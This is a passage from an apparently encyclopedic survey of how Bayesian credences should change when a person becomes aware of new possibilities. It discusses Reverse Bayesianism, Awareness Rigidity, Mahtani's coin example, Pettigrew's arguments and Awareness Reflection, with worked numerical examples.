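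De Canson mainly answers a different complaint, that nobody could have a principled basis for assigning a credence to a catch-all. But someone whose friend loves experimental literature has good reason to expect a gift that is neither a novel nor poetry, and a layperson may understand "supersymmetry" no better than "some other theory". These examples show that catch-alls can be as manageable as ordinary propositions, but not that everyone has one. For a person convinced that their list of options is complete, de Canson falls back on the familiar difficulty that orthodox Bayesianism requires people to recognize every necessary truth, and real people do not.

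The refinement view does not settle the ratio of the probability of an affair to that of warm friends. De Canson separates how to represent awareness growth from which norm governs it, and addresses only the first question. Schipper (2025), in *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism*, lists de Canson among the rule's defenders, but de Canson claims only to take a step toward formulating the rule properly.

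Combining the two would extend the stricter form of Reverse Bayesianism, under which no old credence can change, to every case of awareness growth. The observer could then give the surprise-party hypothesis only the credence already set aside for innocent explanations not yet thought of.

To accommodate the party without any revision, the observer would have needed to give warm friends a 4.2% chance of such a visit from the beginning, with 4 percentage points of that reserved for unknown reasons. With a similar allowance for acquaintances, the probability of an affair after the sighting would have been only 45.3%, but the observer in the story became convinced of one. Someone who reserved too little can either keep the original figure or raise it, and having a catch-all does not determine which. Participants in Becker and colleagues' marble experiment tended to raise their figure when a new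 color appeared.

### Doubt about one's starting credences

Schipper, an economist, shows that someone can apply Reverse Bayesianism faithfully and still appear to violate it, if they are slightly unsure which credences to start from. His example uses abstract propositions, but it can be applied to a simplified observer who considers only an affair and warm friendship. The observer gives a weight of 0.9 to the view that the two are equally likely, and 0.1 to the view that warm friendship is twice as likely as an affair. The observer adopts whichever view has the greater weight, so the ratio between their credences in the two relationships is at first 1 to 1.

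Then the observer thinks of party planning. Reverse Bayesianism doesn't say how likely it is, so each view can grow in many ways. Suppose the equal view splits into ten versions, which put the probability of party planning anywhere from 0 to 90% but keep the two relationships equally likely. Sharing the 0.9 evenly gives each version a weight of 0.09. The other view grows in only one way, with 3/6 for warm friends planning a party and 1/6 for each of the other three combinations. It keeps its weight of 0.1, which is now the largest. (Schipper's worked example prints different fractions for this last view, which would make one proposition three times as likely as the other instead of twice. The fractions here come from an earlier illustration in the same paper and have the right ratio.)

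The observer therefore switches to the view on which warm friendship is twice as likely. Each view's ratio and the total weights of 0.9 and 0.1 stay the same, but the ratio the observer adopts changes from 1:1 to 2:1.

The effect depends on picking a single view. A standard Bayesian would average over the views, giving warm friendship a probability of 0.9 × 1/2 + 0.1 × 2/3, or about 51.7%. After the party comes up, the ten versions together still contribute 0.9 × 1/2 and the remaining view 0.1 × 2/3, so the average doesn't change. Schipper acknowledges that picking the most likely view gives the proposal "a non-Bayesian flavor".

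This mechanism also doesn't explain the Friends example. Any newly noticed detail, even the color of the best friend's curtains, could cause the same switch if it split the equal view into enough versions. The party matters to the observer because it would explain the visit, and an observer who averages would respond to that too.

Schipper also questions why anyone should keep their old ratios once the possibilities behind them turn out to be "defective and incomplete". The observer is in a similar position, since the 94.5% depended on a list of innocent reasons that left out an important one. Schipper still expects the rule to be most useful in the future, because keeping the ratios fixed helps economists work out, for example, how the best menu of contracts changes when people become aware of more. Schipper compares this use of the rule to the common assumption that everyone starts with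 the same prior, which economists make to isolate the effect of information, not necessarily because it is realistic.

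## Whether any general rule survives

Someone persuaded by the Friends example could give up the ratio rule but keep the idea its advocates derived it from, which is that credences should stay the same on the assumption that one of the old possibilities holds.

### Awareness Rigidity

Steele and Stefánsson state that idea precisely and call it Awareness Rigidity. For every proposition A that the person already entertained,

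P+(A | T*) = P(A).

T* is roughly the proposition that one of the old possibilities holds. More precisely, it is one that covers the fewest possibilities now, among the propositions that used to cover them all. When drama occurs to the filmgoer, T* is "thriller or comedy". If a refinement splits every old possibility, T* still covers everything, so the assumption that T* is true adds nothing, and every old credence must stay unchanged.

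In the numerical model of the Friends example, whether the observer satisfies Awareness Rigidity depends on whether the remark about the party is read as an expansion or a refinement, as it did for Karni and Vierø's condition. If the remark is an expansion, T* is "no party planning", which has a credence of 47.9% after the remark. An affair accounts for 45.3 of those points, so the credence in an affair conditional on T* is 45.3/47.9, or 94.5%, the same as before the remark. The observer therefore satisfies Awareness Rigidity while violating Reverse Bayesianism. If the remark is a refinement, T* is "affair, warm friends or acquaintances", of which the observer is certain. Awareness Rigidity then requires the credence in an affair to stay at 94.5%. It does not, so the observer violates both rules.

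This is awkward for Awareness Rigidity, because the observer's reaction seems equally sensible on either reading.

Steele and Stefánsson reject Awareness Rigidity because of cases of refinement, in which old possibilities split into more specific ones. In the example of the simple-minded cinema owner, every old possibility splits, and the rule forbids the filmgoer's change of mind. Steele and Stefánsson leave open whether a rational person could violate the rule in a pure expansion.

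Romanovskiy shows that Reverse Bayesianism and Awareness Rigidity are equivalent in a framework that matches each old proposition with a counterpart among the new ones. The ratio rule there also covers the old certainty, whose counterpart is T*. The ratio of A's probability to that of the old certainty was P(A)/1 and is now P+(A)/P+(T*), which equals P+(A | T*), so keeping the ratio is the same as obeying Awareness Rigidity. But on the expansion reading, the equivalence requires matching "warm friends" with "warm friends, no party", which Steele and Stefánsson reject.

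### Mahtani's coin

A coin example from Mahtani poses a problem for both rules. Someone is about to toss a fair British ten pence coin. You believe that the tails side always shows a lion, so you have a credence of 0.5 in each of heads, tails and lion. Then you realize that some ten pence coins show Stonehenge instead. Suppose you give Stonehenge a credence of 0.1. The coin is still fair, so heads should stay at 0.5 and lion should fall to 0.4.

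Reverse Bayesianism doesn't allow this. It requires heads to remain as likely as tails, and also as likely as lion. Tails and lion must then be equally likely, which leaves a credence of zero for Stonehenge.

Awareness Rigidity lets you give Stonehenge some credence, but you would have to take it from heads as well as lion. T* is "lion or heads", and your credence in lion given T* is 0.4/0.9, or 0.44, whereas the rule requires 0.5. To obey it, you would have to lower both heads and lion from 0.5 to 0.45. Tails would then have a credence of 0.55, although you know the coin is fair.

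Mahtani pairs the coin with a case that has the same form. You are staying with Bob, who rents a room from a landlord living in the same flat, and you hear someone singing in the shower. You give 0.5 to the landlord and 0.5 to Bob, and therefore 0.5 to "a tenant". Then it occurs to you that there might be another tenant. Here it seems right to take credence from the landlord and Bob equally, and to become more confident that the singer is a tenant. With 0.1 for the new possibility in each case, the natural responses are:

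| | Singer | Coin |
|---|---|---|
| Landlord / heads | 0.45 | 0.5 |
| Bob / lion | 0.45 | 0.4 |
| Other tenant / Stonehenge | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Any tenant / tails | 0.55 | 0.5 |

The old credences and the logical relations among the propositions were the same in both cases. Mahtani concludes that no formal restriction on Reverse Bayesianism could give the right answer in both.

The important difference between the cases is that your belief about the lion was based on your belief about tails, and not the other way round. Knowing that the coin is fair doesn't separate them, because before you thought of Stonehenge, you would also have said that a lion had an even chance. A list of credences doesn't show which beliefs are based on which. These cases led Roussos to put the matching of propositions before any ratio rule.

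### Restricted Reverse Bayesianism

Even so, the ratio often should stay the same, as it does when a late entrant joins Bradley's horse race. Steele and Stefánsson identify conditions that guarantee this. Write N for the claim that one of the newly noticed basic propositions is true. Awareness growth is evidentially irrelevant to A versus B if either

- P+(A | N) and P+(B | N) are both zero, or
- P+(A | N)/P+(B | N) = P(A)/P(B).

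The new possibilities either exclude both old propositions, A and B, or leave their relative credences unchanged. Evidential irrelevance requires only that the growth in awareness favor neither A nor B, so the credence in each can still change.

Under Restricted Reverse Bayesianism, the ratio of A's probability to B's stays the same when awareness grows if the growth is evidentially irrelevant to A versus B and Awareness Rigidity holds for those two propositions. Steele and Stefánsson call the second condition "local" Awareness Rigidity.

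The proof for expansion is short. Every possibility now falls under either T* or N, so

P+(A) = P+(A | T*) × P+(T*) + P+(A | N) × P+(N).

By local rigidity, P+(A | T*) equals P(A), and likewise for B. If N excludes both propositions, P+(A | N) and P+(B | N) are zero, so both old credences are multiplied by P+(T*). If the credences given N instead keep their old ratio, then P+(A | N) = c × P(A) and P+(B | N) = c × P(B) for some number c, and both old credences are multiplied by P+(T*) + c × P+(N). When every possibility is refined, local rigidity alone preserves the ratio, because it keeps both credences fixed.

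In the cinema example, adding drama is evidentially irrelevant to "French" versus "German" if the filmgoer has a credence of 0.08 in a French drama and 0.12 in a German drama, but not if those credences are 0.15 and 0.05.

Steele and Stefánsson deny that this rule is a substantive norm. Its conclusion follows from its conditions by the laws of probability, so anyone with coherent credences satisfies it automatically. It can't show that people have revised their credences badly, because it doesn't require them to treat a new possibility as irrelevant. It also applies only to pure expansion and pure refinement. In mixed cases, they say, one could define evidential irrelevance only by whether the ratio stays the same, which would make the rule circular.

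It is still useful for diagnosing the examples. In the Friends example, the old probability ratio of affair to warm friends was 17.9. In the numerical model, only friends and acquaintances plan parties, so the new ratio, given that the pair are planning one, is zero. If people having an affair are as likely as warm friends to make such a visit to plan a party, the ratio given party planning is 1 to 14, the same as before the sighting. Either way, party planning is evidence for warm friends over an affair, so the growth isn't evidentially irrelevant. On the expansion reading, evidential irrelevance is the only condition that fails.

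In the coin example, by contrast, Stonehenge excludes both heads and lion, so the growth is evidentially irrelevant to heads versus lion, yet their ratio should change from 1 to 1.25. An earlier draft of Steele and Stefánsson's rule lacked the condition of local rigidity and would have required equal credences in heads and lion. They credit Mahtani with prompting the revision. The condition stops the rule from giving the wrong answer about the coin, but only by making the rule true by logic alone.

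### No boundary between affected and unaffected beliefs

When a person learns E, conditionalization directly changes their credence in E but keeps their credences conditional on E the same. This distinction gives "change no more than necessary" a definite meaning.

Steele and Stefánsson argue that awareness growth allows no such separation. Their model builds every possibility from basic propositions, so when a person notices a new basic proposition, a new set of possibilities replaces the entire old set. The relations between any old proposition and the others may then change. They conclude that there is no general notion of conservative change for awareness growth.

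The model explains how old beliefs can shift, but not how often they do. The remark about the party gives the observer no reason to change their mind about tomorrow's weather. Steele and Stefánsson acknowledge that they have examined only two candidate rules. Their examples make a general rule look unlikely but don't prove that none exists.

Steele and Stefánsson also offer a milder reading of their conclusion, for people who doubt that rationality constrains how credences change over time. On this reading, conditionalization only describes what it is for someone's credences to remain stable while they learn, and no general description of stability covers awareness growth. The observer's credences might then count as unstable, but that would not make the observer irrational.

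### Attitudes to possibilities one has not noticed

Mahtani instead concludes that the standard description of the person before awareness growth leaves too much out. People can have attitudes to propositions they aren't consciously considering, and these attitudes show up as dispositions.

Suppose you discover that the singer is another tenant. You will be only mildly surprised if this is your first visit and the place looks like shared accommodation, but astonished if Bob and the landlord are close friends whose small flat you have known for years. You hadn't thought of another tenant in either version, so Mahtani argues that the difference in surprise must come from an attitude you already had. That attitude might be an ordinary credence, in which case many supposed examples of unawareness are not genuine, or it might be something a credence doesn't capture.

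If people had such credences all along, conditionalization can explain some of the changes. An unfamiliar tone in the singing might both bring another tenant to mind and be evidence that there is one. But the remark about the party is not obviously evidence of a party, and Mahtani has no complete account of cases where a possibility simply occurs to someone. Mahtani treats these cases as part of a wider problem for Bayesians, since people also change their credences when they notice how familiar propositions are related.

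The proposal fits the observer fairly well. Someone whose birthday is next week will probably take the possibility of a party more seriously than someone whose birthday was last month, even if neither had thought of it before. But if the observer was already disposed to think party planning was a likely reason for the visit, the conviction that it was an affair didn't match that disposition. We would still need to know whether the observer should have followed the disposition or the conviction. Mahtani also sets aside radically new concepts, so the account may not extend to the physicists who had never entertained special relativity.

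### What the arguments for conditionalization support

Another way to look for a rule is to take the arguments for conditionalization and apply them to awareness growth. Pettigrew (2022), in *How Should your Beliefs Change When your Awareness Grows?*, does this with six arguments. They come in three pairs, each with a practical version about the results of choices and an epistemic version about qualities such as accuracy. All six support conditionalization when a person gains evidence, but they disagree about awareness growth:

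| Argument for conditionalization | What it supports when awareness grows |
|---|---|
| Planning to conditionalize has the best expected results | No constraint |
| Any other plan leads to an avoidable loss | The old credences must be a weighted average of the new ones the person might adopt |
| Judged by the old credences, the conditionalized ones have the best expected results | No change to old credences in a refinement; no constraint in an expansion |

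The arguments in the first row break down because calculating a plan's expected results requires a probability for each way the person's awareness might grow, and the person has none. If we extended the person's old credences to supply these probabilities, the arguments would require all the old credences to stay fixed. Pettigrew objects that this begs the question, since it assumes that only extensions of the old credences can legitimately be used to judge the new ones.

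The averaging requirement is too weak to rule out changes in credence that seem arbitrary. Suppose you are evenly split on whether your friend Jan is on the left or the right. You plan to lower your credence in "left" to 5/12 if you come to distinguish socialists from communists, and to raise it to 7/12 if you come to distinguish social from fiscal conservatives. Neither change has any evident motivation, but they average to 1/2, so the plan meets the requirement.

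Pettigrew thinks the ban on any change in credences in a refinement is too strict. Suppose you give 1/3 to each of the possibilities that Jan is a liberal, a centrist or a conservative, because you have no information about any of them. You then learn that liberals divide into ordoliberals and classical liberals. Pettigrew thinks you could reasonably give 1/4 to each of the four positions, which raises "liberal" to 1/2. This is more debatable than the coin example, because you could keep "liberal" at 1/3 and divide that between the two kinds of liberal. Pettigrew replies that nothing obliges us to respect the usual levels of political classification.

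Pettigrew concludes that the arguments bind people only while their old credences keep their "normative authority", meaning that the person still sees the world through them. Awareness growth often removes this authority from some credences but not others. Learning of a new distinction within liberalism may lead you to reconsider Jan's politics, but not your estimate of how many white rhinos are left. Credences typically lose their authority when you realize that you would have had different ones if you had known of the new possibility from the start. This applies to the observer, who would then have had a credence of 45.3% in an affair after the sighting.

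Pettigrew describes this conclusion as close to Steele and Stefánsson's, but it is very permissive because it includes no norm about when old credences should lose their authority. On the refinement reading, an observer who heard about the party and stayed at 94.5% would apparently break no rule. Expansion can give you more reason to abandon the old credences. If you gave 1/3 each to liberal, centrist and conservative, you would pay £1 for each of three bets that return £3 if the corresponding label fits Jan. Once you realize that Jan might be a leftist, you can see that the three bets together can never win you money and might lose you £3.

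Romanovskiy, in a 2022 Amsterdam thesis, is more optimistic. In one example, a game-show contestant, Jill, has to say in which period Offa of Mercia ruled. She has no idea, so she bases her probabilities on the length of each period, giving the Middle Ages 650/2000 and the modern period 200/2000. A friend then mentions the early, high and late Middle Ages. This makes Jill think that the Middle Ages began around 500, not 750, so she raises their probability to 900/2000. The ratio of their probability to that of the modern period rises from 3.25 to 4.5, which violates Reverse Bayesianism.

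Romanovskiy proposes keeping the rule where it works and treating its failure as a sign that the person should set up the problem again. Jill can keep her method and correct the lengths. In other cases the method itself may need to change, and the person should investigate further before choosing new credences. The observer could similarly start again from before the sighting, as in the two-step reply. This is sensible advice, but a person can't use the rule to tell when it fails. Jill can tell only because she already has a reason to think the Middle Ages more likely than before.

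### Planning for what one cannot name

Some philosophers regard conditionalization as a rule about plans. On this view, before learning whether E is true, a person should plan to adopt their current credences given E if E turns out to be true. Awareness growth has no direct equivalent. The observer could not have planned how to respond to first thinking of a surprise party, because making the plan would have required already thinking of one. Pettigrew suggests instead treating an updating plan as a disposition, or as a way to judge a change in credences after it has happened.

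But people can expect to think of something new without knowing what it will be. Steele and Stefánsson's main example is solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by putting reflective particles into the stratosphere. Nobody has tried it on the scale needed to counter climate change, and a policymaker might reasonably expect side effects that nobody can yet describe.

Their model represents these with a "subjective catch-all", which stands for a broad class of possibilities that the person expects to be able to fill in later, not for everything they have failed to consider. The policymaker can give it a probability and a value based on experience. For instance, unforeseen effects of major technologies have often been bad.

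Suppose, for illustration, that the possibilities the policymaker can describe have a total probability of 90%, and that geoengineering is 10 units better than doing without it in each of them. If the catch-all has the remaining 10% and geoengineering would be 100 units worse there, the expected difference is 9 minus 10, or −1. The policymaker should therefore abstain, even though geoengineering is better in every case they can describe. Steele and Stefánsson use this reasoning to show that caution about the unknown is compatible with maximizing expected utility.

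In chapter 7 of their book, Steele and Stefánsson propose a norm called Awareness Reflection. Under this norm, if the only change you expect is growth in your awareness, your current credence in any proposition should equal the average of the credences you might later have, weighted by how likely you think each is. This resembles the averaging requirement in Pettigrew's survey.

They support it with a sure-loss argument, which shows that someone who violates the norm will accept bets that together lose money whatever happens. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that greater awareness will leave you with a credence of 0.4 in sunshine, but your current credence in sunshine, given that this happens, is 0.6. A bookmaker can sell you three bets that you consider fair:

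| Bet | Price | Payout |
|---|---|---|
| Your later credence is 0.4 and it is sunny | $30 | $100 |
| Your later credence is not 0.4 | $30 | $60 |
| Your later credence is 0.4 | $10 | $20 |

You pay $70 in total. If your later credence is not 0.4, you receive $60 and lose $10. If it is 0.4, you receive $20 from the third bet, and the bookmaker offers you $40 for a bet that pays them $100 if it is sunny, which you now consider fair. You owe on the new bet whatever you win on the first, so you are left with the $20 and the $40, and again lose $10.

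The sure-loss argument for Awareness Reflection applies only if you can say what your later credences might be and are sure that nothing will distort your thinking in the meantime. It also doesn't support Reverse Bayesianism. Suppose you give 0.4 to sunny weather, 0.4 to cloudy weather and 0.2 to something you haven't thought of. You expect that greater awareness will change the first two to either 0.6 and 0.2 or 0.2 and 0.6, with equal probability. Your expected credence in each is still 0.4, so you satisfy Awareness Reflection. But you are certain that one will become three times as likely as the other, which violates Reverse Bayesianism's requirement that their ratio stay the same. Steele and Stefánsson see no general sure-loss argument for Reverse Bayesianism or Awareness Rigidity, because people often don't anticipate awareness growth.

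Awareness Reflection would constrain an observer who did expect to hear new explanations. Someone with a credence of 94.5% in an affair could consistently assign a chance of at most about one in ten to greater awareness lowering it to 45.3%. If they thought the chance was one in three, their credence in an affair should already be no higher than about 82%.
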